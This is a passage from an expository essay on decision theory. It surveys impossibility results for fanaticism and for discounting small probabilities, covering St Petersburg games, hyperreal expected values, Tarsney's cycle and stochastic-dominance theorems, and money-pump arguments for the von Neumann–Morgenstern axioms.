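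The assumption about replacing prizes is close to Independence, which lets the agent improve one part of a mixture at a time. She can improve any finite number of prizes by applying Independence repeatedly. The contradiction appears only when she improves all of them at once.

### One game in each galaxy

Separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on lives it does not affect, leads to a similar contradiction. Russell adapts a construction by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. It uses the original St Petersburg game, in which the number of people saved is 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a copy that saves one fewer person at each step. The original is better because it stochastically dominates the copy.

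A copy's outcome can depend on the coin in more than one way. Suppose someone also tosses a bonus coin. The first copy saves one person if the bonus coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the copy saves one fewer than twice the number the original saves. The second copy does the same with the bonus coin's heads and tails reversed. Each copy therefore has a 1/2 chance of saving one person, a 1/4 chance of saving three, a 1/8 chance of saving seven and so on.

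| | Bonus heads, toss 1 | Bonus heads, toss 2 | Bonus heads, toss 3 | Bonus tails, toss 1 | Bonus tails, toss 2 | Bonus tails, toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| First copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Second copy | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both copies together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Original game twice | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose the first copy is in our galaxy and the second is in a distant one. By Separability, replacing the first copy with the original game is an improvement, because it is better in our galaxy and changes nothing in the distant one. Replacing the second copy is another improvement for the same reason. But after both replacements, the same number of people survive in every state as before.

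If only the number of happy lives matters, stochastic dominance and Separability contradict each other, and the proof does not involve fanaticism. Russell also proves a more general version that replaces the assumption that only the number matters with Compensation between regions. An agent can keep Separability by rejecting Compensation, for instance by giving each galaxy its own bounded utility function and adding the results. Her total utility would then be bounded, so she would no longer be a fanatic.

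### The same chances, with opposite results

The argument for fanaticism combined Anteriority, under which only each individual's chances matter, with Superdominance, but these two principles also contradict each other. Superdominance is one of the weakest dominance principles and applies only when every outcome of one prospect is better than every outcome of the other.

The table shows the first three states of a programme that affects who is born and how well they fare. The states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For simplicity, suppose that one unhappy life exactly cancels one happy life.

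| Group | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (1,000 people) | Happy | Unhappy | Unhappy |
| Second group (2,000 people) | Never born | Happy | Unhappy |
| Third group (4,000 people) | Never born | Never born | Happy |
| Happy lives minus unhappy lives | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each later state has a new happy group, twice the size of the last, while all the earlier groups are unhappy. The new group always outnumbers the earlier ones combined by 1,000, so the programme makes the world better in every state. A second programme swaps the happy and unhappy lives, so it makes the world worse in every state. By Superdominance, the first programme is better than the second.

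But every individual has the same chances under both programmes. Members of the first group have a 1/2 chance of a happy life and a 1/2 chance of an unhappy one, since the states after the first have a combined probability of 1/2. Members of the second group have a 1/4 chance of each and otherwise never exist, and members of the third have a 1/8 chance of each. By Anteriority, the two programmes are equally good.

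The general proof requires only that adding enough good lives to the worse of two outcomes can always make it the better one, and that adding enough bad lives to the better outcome can always make it the worse one. Happy and unhappy lives need not cancel one for one. Kowalczyk's volcano argument runs into the same kind of contradiction. Tarsney concludes that we must choose between judging a prospect by what it offers each individual and judging it by how good its outcomes are as a whole. He chooses the second because he already doubts that we can match individuals across possible worlds.

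### Keeping to finitely many outcomes

A fanatic can restrict Anteriority and Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, since her arguments from these principles use only finitely many states. Russell confirms that the restricted form of Separability is consistent with stochastic dominance, though he finds no good reason for the restriction.

The programme with the growing groups suggests a possible reason for the restriction. Suppose it stops after three states. For everybody to keep the same chances, all three groups must be unhappy in a last state, which has the remaining probability of 1/8. Those 7,000 unhappy lives exactly offset the 7/8 chance of a gain of 1,000. However many states we add before stopping, there is still a last state with a loss large enough to offset the gains. Only the infinite version has no such state, much as a gambler who doubles his stake after every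 loss is sure to come out ahead only if he can keep playing for ever.

The two-galaxy construction also depends on having no last state. If the game stopped after three tosses, each copy would have a one-in-16 chance of saving 15 people, while the original could never save more than eight. The original would no longer dominate the copies. So a fanatic can fairly say that these contradictions come from infinite games, not from her views about finite ones.

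She could go further and refuse to rank infinite games at all. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would allow this, since the basic theorem does not cover such games. The essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that an agent can obey the axioms even if her preferences between finite gambles don't determine her preferences between infinite ones. But she would have trouble if she tried to rank the infinite games too. Russell cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that if utility has no limit, nobody can explicitly construct a complete ranking of all prospects that satisfies a form of Independence. Proving that such rankings exist requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without providing a way to define them.

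One commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests excluding only the prospects that cause trouble. An agent's utilities could then be unbounded, as long as she considers extremely good and bad events unlikely enough for her expected utilities to stay finite. They remain finite if she mixes finitely many such prospects or learns something that had a positive probability.

This position is coherent as long as her beliefs stay within these limits. Russell and Isaacs note that questions with infinitely many possible answers are normal, since nobody can list in advance everything that might be outside a window. Russell adds that there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like, some extremely good or bad. Infinitely many possibilities are not a problem if their probabilities fall fast enough, as they do under Yudkowsky's combined penalty, but even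 slight doubt about that penalty can make her expected utilities diverge again.

### Accepting a dominated choice

A fanatic can also admit that the two-coin pump works but deny that it shows anything wrong with her. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that a rational agent need not choose dominant options in infinite cases. Tarsney considers this the fanatic's best reply, though he still thinks the pump is a serious objection to her view.

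Russell and Isaacs distinguish two arguments for this view. One concerns cases in which every option is worse than some other option. Suppose an agent can name any whole number and will save that many people. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better, so it would be unfair to blame her for choosing a dominated option. But this does not excuse the agent with the two coins, because she could have taken Better Blue and kept it, and no other available plan was sure to do better.

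The second argument is that the fanatic cannot control her later choices. Each choice is reasonable when she makes it, and the bad result is a misfortune, as when two rational players fail to cooperate in a game. This argument covers the two coins, but as Russell and Isaacs observe, it does not depend on infinity. A tail discounter who pays $10 to stop a trader from making an offer also cannot control her later choices, so if that excuses the fanatic, it excuses the discounter too. Resolute choice would also solve the problem for both.

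So a fanatic cannot consistently use this excuse and still treat money pumps as proof that discounting is irrational. But she can say her own case is less serious, because a trader with a coin and a chance of a large prize can exploit the tail discounter, whereas exploiting the fanatic takes an endless series of ever larger prizes that nobody has the resources to provide.

### Infinite expected values

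An agent can try to value infinite games more precisely instead of leaving them out. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) offers a method that uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Ord argues that this method undermines a common argument for bounded utility.

In the St Petersburg game, each toss adds one expected life, so the running totals of the infinite sum are 1, 2, 3 and so on. In ordinary mathematics, we can say only that these totals grow without limit. Ord treats the whole sequence as a single infinite number, ω. Doubling all the prizes gives totals of 2, 4, 6 and so on, which is 2ω. A 1/2 chance of playing the original game is worth ω/2. The copy that saves one person fewer has totals of 1/2, 1¼, 2⅛ and so on, which come to almost exactly ω − 1. The agent can now say the original is better than the copy by about one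 life.

The method also restores some sensible comparisons between risks. Suppose one option has a 99% chance of the St Petersburg game and a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, and another reverses those chances. On the usual account, both have infinite expected value. With hyperreal values, the first is worth about 0.99ω and the second about 0.01ω, so the first is far better.

An agent who accepts infinite values has to give up Continuity. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the game is worth ω/10¹², which is still larger than any ordinary number, so no mixture of the game and saving nobody, with an ordinary probability, is worth exactly 1,000 lives. Giving up Continuity may be acceptable, since many people already doubt it at extreme stakes. But doing so does not stop the money pump. Green has infinite value before the coin lands, and every result of the blue coin is finite,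 so the agent still swaps.

Russell and Isaacs had already raised a difficulty for any theory that gives the game a value of its own, including a hyperreal value. Suppose some outcome has exactly the same value as the game. The game is worth more than every finite prize, so this outcome must be too. But then getting it for certain is better than anything the game could produce, so it must be better than the game. Saving one person a year forever would be such an outcome, because its value is also 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω. The calculation makes it equal to the game, although the game can only ever save a finite number of people.

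The value of a game can also depend on the order in which she adds its terms. If she adds the first copy in the two-galaxy table toss by toss, combining the heads and tails results of the bonus coin, each toss contributes exactly one life and the total is ω. If she adds its prizes from smallest to largest, she gets almost exactly ω − 1, even though the outcomes and their probabilities are the same. If she always starts with the smallest prize, the two copies are each worth about ω − 1 but together are worth 2ω, so separability fails, as Russell's proof shows it must if she respects stochastic dominance.

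Some games have no definite value even when the order of the terms is fixed. Suppose a game saves n × 2ⁿ people if the first heads comes on an odd toss n, and kills that many if it comes on an even one. Its expected value is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, with running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, …. To turn such a sequence into a single number, one has to decide whether the odd or the even positions count. Mathematicians make all such decisions at once with an object called an ultrafilter, which nobody can specify completely. Ord shows that the sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions count and −ω/2 if the even ones do. He treats it as indeterminate whether such a sum is above zero. An agent who follows him therefore cannot say whether playing this game is better or worse than not playing, so she gives up Completeness as well as Continuity.

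## How much any consistent scheme can limit

The contradictions fanatics face all involve games with infinitely many outcomes. People who reject fanaticism face a contradiction even in games with finitely many outcomes if they try to limit the influence of small differences in probability as well as small probabilities.

### Small differences between likely outcomes

In most of the choices so far, the long shot was a gamble that would almost certainly save nobody. Tarsney points out that real choices rarely look like this. A voter's candidate might already have a 50% chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. Likewise, humanity might die out or survive whether or not a donor gives her money away, and at best her donation slightly reduces the risk of extinction.

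Suppose V people live in a distant colony that has a 50% chance of surviving. An agent can either save 1,000 people elsewhere for certain or raise the colony's chance of surviving by one in a trillion. Every outcome now has a probability of about one half. But if she maximises expected lives saved, she still abandons the 1,000 once V exceeds 10¹⁵, the same takeover point as before. Anyone who thought her choice fanatical in the original case will probably think so here too.

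A voter might reply that her choice does involve a small probability, the chance that her vote changes the result. Tarsney answers that she should care about how things turn out, not about how much of the outcome is due to her. And her chance of making a difference may not be small. If history is sensitive enough to minor disturbances, almost anything she does might have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and a nearly equal chance of preventing one.

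To cover such cases, an opponent of fanaticism needs a broader principle than narrow anti-fanaticism, which only compares a sure good with a small chance of a prize. Tarsney calls the broader principle general anti-fanaticism. It uses the idea of an improvement, which is any rule that turns each outcome into a better one, such as saving 1,000 more people whatever else happens. Let G be a good outcome, B a worse one, and q the chance of G to begin with. General anti-fanaticism requires that, for some improvement I and some probability p above zero, the agent prefers

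I(G) with probability q, and otherwise I(B)

to

G with probability q + p, and otherwise B

for every G, B and q, and that she also does so for every shift smaller than p. Narrow anti-fanaticism is the special case in which q is zero. The principle also has a version for losses, on which she should accept a small enough increase in the risk of any disaster to avoid some large enough certain loss.

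Under this requirement, a person's preferences will form a cycle however large an improvement and however small a p she chooses. This holds even for an improvement of a billion lives and a p of one in a trillion.

### Four plans and a cycle

Suppose an agent prefers saving 1,000 more people for certain to any shift in probability of one quarter or less. A quarter is much too high for a sensible threshold, but it keeps the example short. A draw with four equally likely results determines how many people each of these plans saves, in thousands:

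| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Plan 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each plan adds 1,000 people saved to the previous plan in every state, then subtracts 4,000 in one state. Plan 0 and Plan 1 can both be reached from a starting point that saves nobody in state 1 and 4,000 people in each of the others. Saving 1,000 more people in every state gives Plan 1. Moving a probability of 1/4 from the worse outcome to the better one gives Plan 0. The agent prefers the sure gain of 1,000 to the shift in probability, so she prefers Plan 1 to Plan 0.

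The other steps work the same way, from starting points of (1, 1, 5, 5), (2, 2, 2, 6) and (3, 3, 3, 3). She therefore prefers Plan 1 to Plan 0, Plan 2 to Plan 1, Plan 3 to Plan 2 and Plan 4 to Plan 3. But Plan 4 is the same as Plan 0, so her preferences form a cycle. Only the last step starts from a certain outcome, which is why narrow anti-fanaticism alone does not produce the cycle.

Tarsney proves the theorem with a chain whose last plan is worse than its first. If each step subtracts 5 instead of 4, the plans are (5, 5, 5, 5), (1, 6, 6, 6), (2, 2, 7, 7), (3, 3, 3, 8) and (4, 4, 4, 4). The agent prefers each plan to the one before it, but the first saves 5,000 people for certain and the last saves 4,000 for certain. If she also prefers the better of two sure outcomes, she prefers the first plan to the last, so her preferences form a cycle.

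The proof works for any threshold p. We use n equally likely states, with n large enough that 1/n is no greater than p. Each step adds one improvement in every state and removes n + 1 improvements from a different state. After n steps, every state is worse off by one improvement. With a threshold of one in a million, the chain has about a million steps, each of which saves 1,000 more people in every state and about a billion fewer in one of them. With a threshold of one in a trillion, each step puts about 10¹⁵ lives at risk, which is the original takeover point, so the proof works without the mugger's enormous numbers.

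The theorem has three premises:

- No best outcome: for every outcome, there is a better one.
- Minimal dominance: if one outcome is better than another, the agent prefers getting it for certain.
- Acyclicity: strict preferences never form a cycle.

These premises are much weaker than Anteriority, Separability or Independence. Value need not be unlimited for there to be no best outcome. It is enough that someone could always live one more happy day. A few people would say that there is a best outcome. Leibniz thought the actual world was the best possible one, and someone who believes that only suffering matters might say the same of an empty world. Tarsney considers Acyclicity the easiest premise to give up, although he thinks giving it up would be a serious drawback.

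The cycles can at least be very long. An agent who disregards differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. At one swap a second, a trader would need about 32 million years to take her through a cycle of that length. But her preferences are cyclic whether or not anybody trades with her. If she could choose any plan in the cycle, she would always prefer another to the one she chose.

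Tarsney compares the theorem with an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit against the view that a large benefit to one person outweighs small benefits to any number of others. Suppose that, for each of a million people in turn, we can give either that person an extra year of life or everyone an extra minute. Choosing the year every time gives everyone one extra year, while choosing the minute every time gives everyone a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. A defender of the view can sometimes reply that small benefits never add up to a large one, as perhaps no number of licks of a lollipop is worth a close friendship. A defender of general anti-fanaticism cannot make this reply, because n shifts of 1/n in probability always add up to certainty.

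If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, she must reject at least one step in the chain from 5,000 to 4,000. So for any improvement and any p, there is some case in which she prefers a shift of p or less to the sure improvement. The theorem does not show that she must be a fanatic, however. Tarsney regards the result as a very weak form of fanaticism, since it leaves open which step she rejects, and she may still refuse every one-in-a-trillion gamble against a sure 1,000 lives.

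### Which steps each scheme accepts

The next table shows how several schemes respond to the four plans. The bounded function is v/(v + 10⁶), as before. The tail discounter cuts 1% from each end. "Levels off at 4" means that saving more than 4,000 people adds no utility.

| | Plan 0 to 1 | Plan 1 to 2 | Plan 2 to 3 | Plan 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
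| Bounded utility | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Tail discounting | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Quantile discounting | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Utility that levels off at 4 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

An agent with a bounded utility function avoids the cycle because she does not limit the effect of every small shift in probability. Suppose a colony of 10¹⁶ people is very likely to survive, and she can either save 1,000 people elsewhere or slightly reduce the risk to the colony. If the colony survives, her utility is already close to its limit, so saving the 1,000 adds almost nothing. If the colony dies, saving them adds about 0.001. The sure rescue is therefore worth about a thousandth as much as removing all the remaining risk to the colony.

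She lets the 1,000 people die whenever she can instead remove more than about a thousandth of the colony's risk. If the colony has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, a reduction of one in a million is enough, and if the chance is one in a billion, a reduction of one in a trillion is enough. The safer the colony, the smaller the reduction in risk she will choose over saving the 1,000. Tarsney likewise concludes that an agent with a bounded utility function who thinks human extinction is unlikely, and otherwise expects the future to go very well, may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life.

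Tail discounting limits small differences even less, because it gives full weight to any shift outside the tails. If the colony has V people and a 50% chance of surviving, a tail discounter abandons the 1,000 once V exceeds 9.8 × 10¹⁴. She is slightly more willing to do this than someone who maximises expected lives saved.

### Comparing quantiles

Tarsney describes another way of ignoring small probabilities, quantile discounting, which does satisfy general anti-fanaticism. It lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options at each point along the line. For example, it compares the worst 1% of one option with the worst 1% of the other. If the long shot is better over only a very small part of the line, and the safe option is better over a large enough part, the agent prefers the safe option, no matter how much better the long shot is over its part.

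When the colony starts with a 50% chance of survival, the sure rescue is better by 1,000 lives at almost every quantile. Raising the colony's chance is better only over one trillionth of the quantile range, in the middle, where the colony survives instead of dying. A quantile discounter with a threshold of one in a million therefore saves the 1,000 however large V is, and she would do the same whatever the colony's starting chance.

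But she accepts every step in the four plans if her threshold is one quarter. Plan 1, for example, saves 1,000 more people than Plan 0 over three quarters of the line and 3,000 fewer over the remaining quarter. Each later plan is also better than the one before it over three quarters of the line and worse over one quarter, yet the last plan is the same as the first. The cycle works like Condorcet's voting paradox, with four quarters of the probability in place of the voters.

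### A point at which nothing more counts

An agent can satisfy general anti-fanaticism and still maximise expected utility if her utility function reaches its maximum. The bounded function used so far only approaches its limit, so another life always adds some utility. Tarsney considers a function that stops rising once a trillion people have long, happy lives and stops falling once a trillion have long, miserable ones. A large enough improvement then brings every outcome up to the maximum, so no long shot can have a higher expected utility than getting that improvement for certain.

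This violates Minimal dominance. The agent agrees that two trillion happy lives are better than one trillion, but she would give up nothing to get the extra trillion. She could instead deny that two trillion are better, but Tarsney thinks that whether saving a life makes the world better should not depend on what would be convenient for a theory of choice under risk.

She also gets very little in return. Suppose the colony has a trillion people, and her utility rises in proportion to the number of survivors until it reaches its maximum at that number. Saving 1,000 people elsewhere would raise her utility only if the colony dies, and then by only a billionth of the maximum. If the colony has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, she will abandon the 1,000 people to reduce that risk by anything more than one in a trillion. The only improvements she always prefers to small shifts in probability are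 those that guarantee maximum utility whatever else happens. They would have to turn even a world of a trillion miserable people into one of a trillion happy people, which no real choice could do.

The remaining possibility is to leave some plans unranked. Tarsney describes an agent whose only initial preference between the plans is for saving 5,000 people for certain over saving 4,000 for certain. Each time she swaps plans, she comes to regard the new plan as at least as good as the old one. She can accept the swaps from saving 5,000 for certain to (1, 6, 6, 6), then (2, 2, 7, 7), then (3, 3, 3, 8). She must then refuse the last swap, to saving 4,000 for certain, because she now regards her current plan as at least as good as saving 5,000 for certain, which she prefers to saving 4,000.

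With a one-in-a-million threshold, she can accept 999,999 sure gains before she has to refuse one. Tarsney thinks this might be unreasonable but is not obviously irrational. But it leaves her in an odd position for someone who dislikes long shots. She is almost certain to save 2,000 fewer people than under her original plan, in return for a one-in-a-million chance of saving nearly a billion more.

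### What uncertainty about other lives can require

The cycle theorem implies that a consistent agent must sometimes let a small shift in probability decide her choice, but it does not identify the cases. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reaches more definite conclusions by considering an agent's background uncertainty, which is her uncertainty about value that her present choice cannot affect. He assumes only that she never chooses an option that another option stochastically dominates.

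Suppose she can either do nothing or take a gamble that saves two people if a coin lands heads and kills one if it lands tails. Neither option dominates the other, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death and the gamble is more likely to save two people. Now suppose she cares about the total number of people who survive anywhere, and has only a vague idea how many will survive without her help.

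Her chance of reaching a total of at least 100 depends on how many people would survive anyway. If that number is 98 or 99, she reaches 100 only by taking the gamble and succeeding. If it is exactly 100, she falls short only by taking the gamble and failing. The gamble is therefore more likely than doing nothing to reach 100, unless a background of exactly 100 is at least as probable as 98 and 99 combined. The same test applies to every other total. If she is so uncertain that neighbouring totals are always about equally likely, the gamble is more likely to reach every total, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

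Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem generalises this. Without the background, two options can differ in how likely they are to achieve at least a given amount of good. The first option's sum is the total of these differences over all the amounts it is more likely to achieve, and the second option's sum is defined in the same way. Once the background is included, the first option dominates if its sum divided by the second's exceeds the largest ratio between the background's probability densities at any two points no farther apart than the best and worst results of the options.

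For example, one option might offer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and another a 51% chance of saving ten. Only an odd attitude to risk would favour the second, but stochastic dominance does not rule it out when there is no background. For each n from 11 to 1,000, the first option is 50 percentage points more likely to save at least n people, and these differences add up to 495. For each n from 1 to 10, the second is one point more likely to do so, and these differences add up to 0.1. The first sum is 4,950 times the second.

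A modest background might have a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero, with probabilities that fall exponentially on either side. Its density at any point is then at most 400 times its density 1,000 lives away. Since 4,950 is larger than 400, adding this background makes the 50% chance of saving 1,000 people stochastically dominant, so every agent who respects stochastic dominance must choose it.

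The difference between the two sums equals the difference between the options' expected values, so the option with the higher expected value has the larger sum. As the background spreads out, the ratio between its densities at nearby points falls towards one. The option with the higher expected value therefore dominates if the background is spread out enough and its tails are heavy enough.

### The sure gain divided by the spread

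How much spread is enough depends on the gamble's probability. With the same modest background, Tarsney considers an option that has a 50% chance of killing one person. If it also has a chance of saving two people, its expected value is positive when that chance exceeds 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing at almost the same threshold, about 25.2%. If it could save 2,000 people instead, its expected value is positive when the chance exceeds 0.025%, but it dominates doing nothing only above about 0.3%, a threshold about twelve times as high.

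The Lower Bound Theorem explains why a larger prize cannot always make up for a smaller probability. Suppose the agent can save s people for certain or take a gamble that saves V people with probability p. For a total near the middle of the background distribution, the sure rescue raises the chance of reaching that total by the probability that the background falls short of it by no more than s. The gamble raises the chance by at most p, however large V is. It therefore cannot dominate if p is much smaller than the probability that the background falls within that narrow range.

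That chance is roughly the sure gain divided by the background's spread, meaning the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background. Tarsney estimates that this approximation is typically correct to within a factor of ten. When the prize is much larger than the spread, the gamble does dominate above roughly the same probability.

| Spread of the background, in lives | Threshold against saving 1 person | Threshold against saving 1,000 people |
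|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 10¹² | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in a trillion |

Tarsney considers a spread of 10⁹ lives a cautious estimate for anyone who cares about the total value in the universe. Suppose such an agent must choose between saving one person for certain and attempting to prevent a catastrophe in which 10⁵² future lives would be lost. If the attempt has a one-in-10-million chance of success, she must choose it. If it has a chance of 10⁻³⁰, its expected value is still 10²² lives, but she may save the one person instead without violating stochastic dominance. Replacing 10⁵² with an infinite number would hardly change the probability above which she must choose the attempt.

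This result constrains almost every scheme for discounting a large value. An agent whose utility is a bounded function of total value respects stochastic dominance, as does a tail discounter, so both must take the gamble when its probability is above the threshold. A quantile discounter must take it too, because once the background is included, the gamble is better than the sure rescue at every quantile. Below the threshold, stochastic dominance does not rank the two options, so the schemes can disagree with one another and with expected value.

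The original choice, between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving V people, is near the threshold when the spread is about 10¹⁵. An agent whose uncertainty is much narrower than that may refuse the gamble however large V is. If her uncertainty is much wider, she must accept the gamble once V is large enough, even if she adopted her scheme to refuse it.

### Tails, Methuselah and an infinite universe

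The background must have tails that fall no faster than exponentially, meaning there is a fixed limit on how much more likely one total can be than the next. A background with a sharp edge does not meet this condition. If the agent is certain that the total cannot be below zero without her contribution, the coin gamble creates a chance of ending up at minus one, so it cannot dominate doing nothing.

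A normal distribution also narrowly fails to produce stochastic dominance. With a standard deviation of a million lives, the coin gamble is more likely to reach any given total, except totals about 480,000 standard deviations or more below the mean. The probability of such a total is far smaller than any that people worry about in Pascal's mugging, but it is enough to prevent dominance. The result is therefore rather fragile, because it depends on probabilities that nobody could estimate from experience.

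Tarsney offers several reasons to expect heavy tails. If the tails fell faster than exponentially, the agent would have to be more and more confident, as the totals grew, that each was likelier than the next, although she has hardly any evidence to tell them apart. The total also depends on the size of the universe, which is much larger than the part we can observe and has no known upper limit. And if she gives any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, her overall uncertainty has heavy tails, because the heaviest-tailed distribution in a mixture contributes most of the probability far from the centre.

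A choice between two rescues can depend on what she believes about other galaxies, which may still seem absurd. Tarsney defends this with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. In a second version, he also owns a box that will later add a random number of happy years to his life, or take some away and perhaps leave him with unhappy ones. There is a 50% chance that the number is within 10,000 of zero. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching every possible total, including 100 happy years, so he has lost his reason for choosing the certain 100.

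But if the box opened before he chose, Methuselah could reasonably take the sure 100 years whatever number it showed, and he knows this while the box is still closed. Wilkinson found the same pattern absurd in his Indus Valley example and concluded that the agent should have been a fanatic all along. Tarsney accepts the pattern. He holds that an agent should respond to the chances she faces now, and that the gamble keeps its advantage even if she would choose differently if she knew more.

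The proof also requires the background to be independent of the choice and its results. Some of our largest uncertainties violate this condition. For example, whether insects can suffer affects both the value of a programme to help them and the value of the 10¹⁹ insects we cannot help. An agent who is unsure about this cannot apply the theorems directly, although she might be able to use them separately for each answer.

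She must also measure the total as the value of her own contribution plus the value of everything else. This suits a utilitarian, and Tarsney argues that it also covers people who care about other things, provided that total welfare contributes separately to how good they think an option is. But it excludes someone who cares only about the people near her, unless she is also very uncertain about them. The total's meaning is also unclear if the universe is infinite, a possibility that Tarsney leaves largely unresolved.

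## Whether an agent who can be exploited is irrational

Most objections to discounting schemes rely on money pumps, and so does the strongest objection to fanaticism. Kosonen's pump exploits an agent who ignores small probabilities, and the two-coin pump exploits a fanatic. Concluding that either agent's preferences are irrational requires further premises, all of which philosophers have challenged.

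### One claim and two choices

Allais's lottery provides a short example. An official is about to draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the agent owns a claim that pays $2,500 if he draws any of tickets 1 to 33. If he draws one of tickets 1 to 34, he will tell her so, without saying which, and offer her $2,400 for the claim. Before the draw, she can pay him $5 not to make this offer. She therefore has three plans:

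| Plan | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the $5 | $2,495 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Don't pay, then sell the claim | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Don't pay, then keep the claim | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose that, like many people, she prefers $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, by a margin of more than $5, but also prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Her preferences then violate Independence. The argument that they are irrational uses three premises, which Tarsney states in his case against fanaticism:

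- Preferential Choice: at her last choice, an agent must not take an option if she prefers another.
- Sophisticated Choice: at earlier choices, she must treat her predictable later choices as fixed and do the best she can given them.
- Non-Domination: if her preferences are rational, she chooses rationally, and she knows what she will face, she never takes an action that can only be part of a dominated plan.

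Preferential Choice implies that she would sell the claim if the official made his offer. Sophisticated Choice implies that she treats that sale as settled, so before the draw she is choosing between paying and selling. She prefers to pay the $5, so she does. But if she had not paid and had then kept the claim, she would have been $5 richer whichever ticket he drew. Non-Domination therefore implies that her preferences are irrational.

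The argument works only if she knows the whole arrangement in advance, since otherwise we could blame her ignorance. It also assumes that she wants the $5. Preferential Choice rests on a less obvious assumption, that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this Decision-Tree Separability. So once the official has announced that he drew one of the first 34 tickets, the other 66 no longer matter.

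She could avoid paying by ignoring Sophisticated Choice. She would then plan to keep the claim, because she likes that plan best, but sell it when the time came. This avoids a certain loss but leaves her with the plan she ranks last. Gustafsson shows that ignoring Sophisticated Choice doesn't protect everybody, because the academic with cyclic preferences can still lose money to the dean if he picks his favourite plan at each stage without asking whether he will carry it out.

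### An argument for each axiom

Gustafsson tries to defend all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with money pumps. The official's offer is based on his pump against violations of Independence, and the dean's offers come from his argument against cyclic preferences.

Transitivity also excludes some preferences that do not form a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. If any small sum would break her indifference, a trader can create a cycle. She would give up three lumps for two lumps and a cent, and two lumps for one lump and another cent. If she then pays ten cents to get back to three lumps, she is eight cents poorer.

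The standard theorem requires a slightly stronger form of Independence than the official's offer supports. This form must also exclude an agent who prefers one prospect to another but becomes indifferent once each is mixed with the same third prospect. Someone who ignores small probabilities and has no tie-break does this. To cover such cases, Gustafsson adds a weak form of stochastic dominance, along with Completeness and Transitivity.

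For Continuity, Gustafsson admits that he has only "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who would not accept any chance of sudden death to get a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small. A trader can therefore take her money and be almost certain to have given her nothing useful in return. But she does not lose for certain, because the payment might save her life. Gustafsson therefore has to assume that a rational agent also avoids nearly certain losses, and he grants that this may be less plausible than the ban on certain ones. He also concedes that the payment might be justified if death is infinitely worse for her than missing a candy bar.

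This concession helps an agent who ranks present lives strictly above future ones. Her ranking violates only Continuity. Because it satisfies Independence, she has no reason at any later choice to abandon the plan she ranked highest at the start. Nobody can therefore lead her into a certain loss, as long as her options have finitely many outcomes.

### Keeping to a plan

The owner of the claim would lose nothing if she planned to keep it and then refused the $2,400. This is resolute choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen is its best-known defender. Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) describes McClennen's view that a good plan is a compromise between an agent's earlier and later selves that can benefit both.

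The example fits this description. If she cannot trust herself to refuse the offer, she pays to prevent it, and after the announcement she has a 33-in-34 chance of $2,495. If she is resolute, she has the same chance of $2,500. She prefers being resolute both before and after the draw.

Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies by the time she has to act on it. After the announcement, her alternative to keeping the claim is $2,400 in cash instead of a claim that cost her $5, and she prefers the cash. Tarsney agrees that people should stick to their plans when weakness of will tempts them not to. But her preference for the cash is fully considered, and he sees no reason why she should follow an earlier preference instead.

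Perhaps making the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants the $2,400. She then keeps the claim willingly, but Gustafsson points out that she avoids exploitation only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to show are irrational. Or perhaps making the plan leaves her unable to sell. But binding herself in this way is an extra option that the official never offered, and if he did offer it, he could charge more than it was worth to her.

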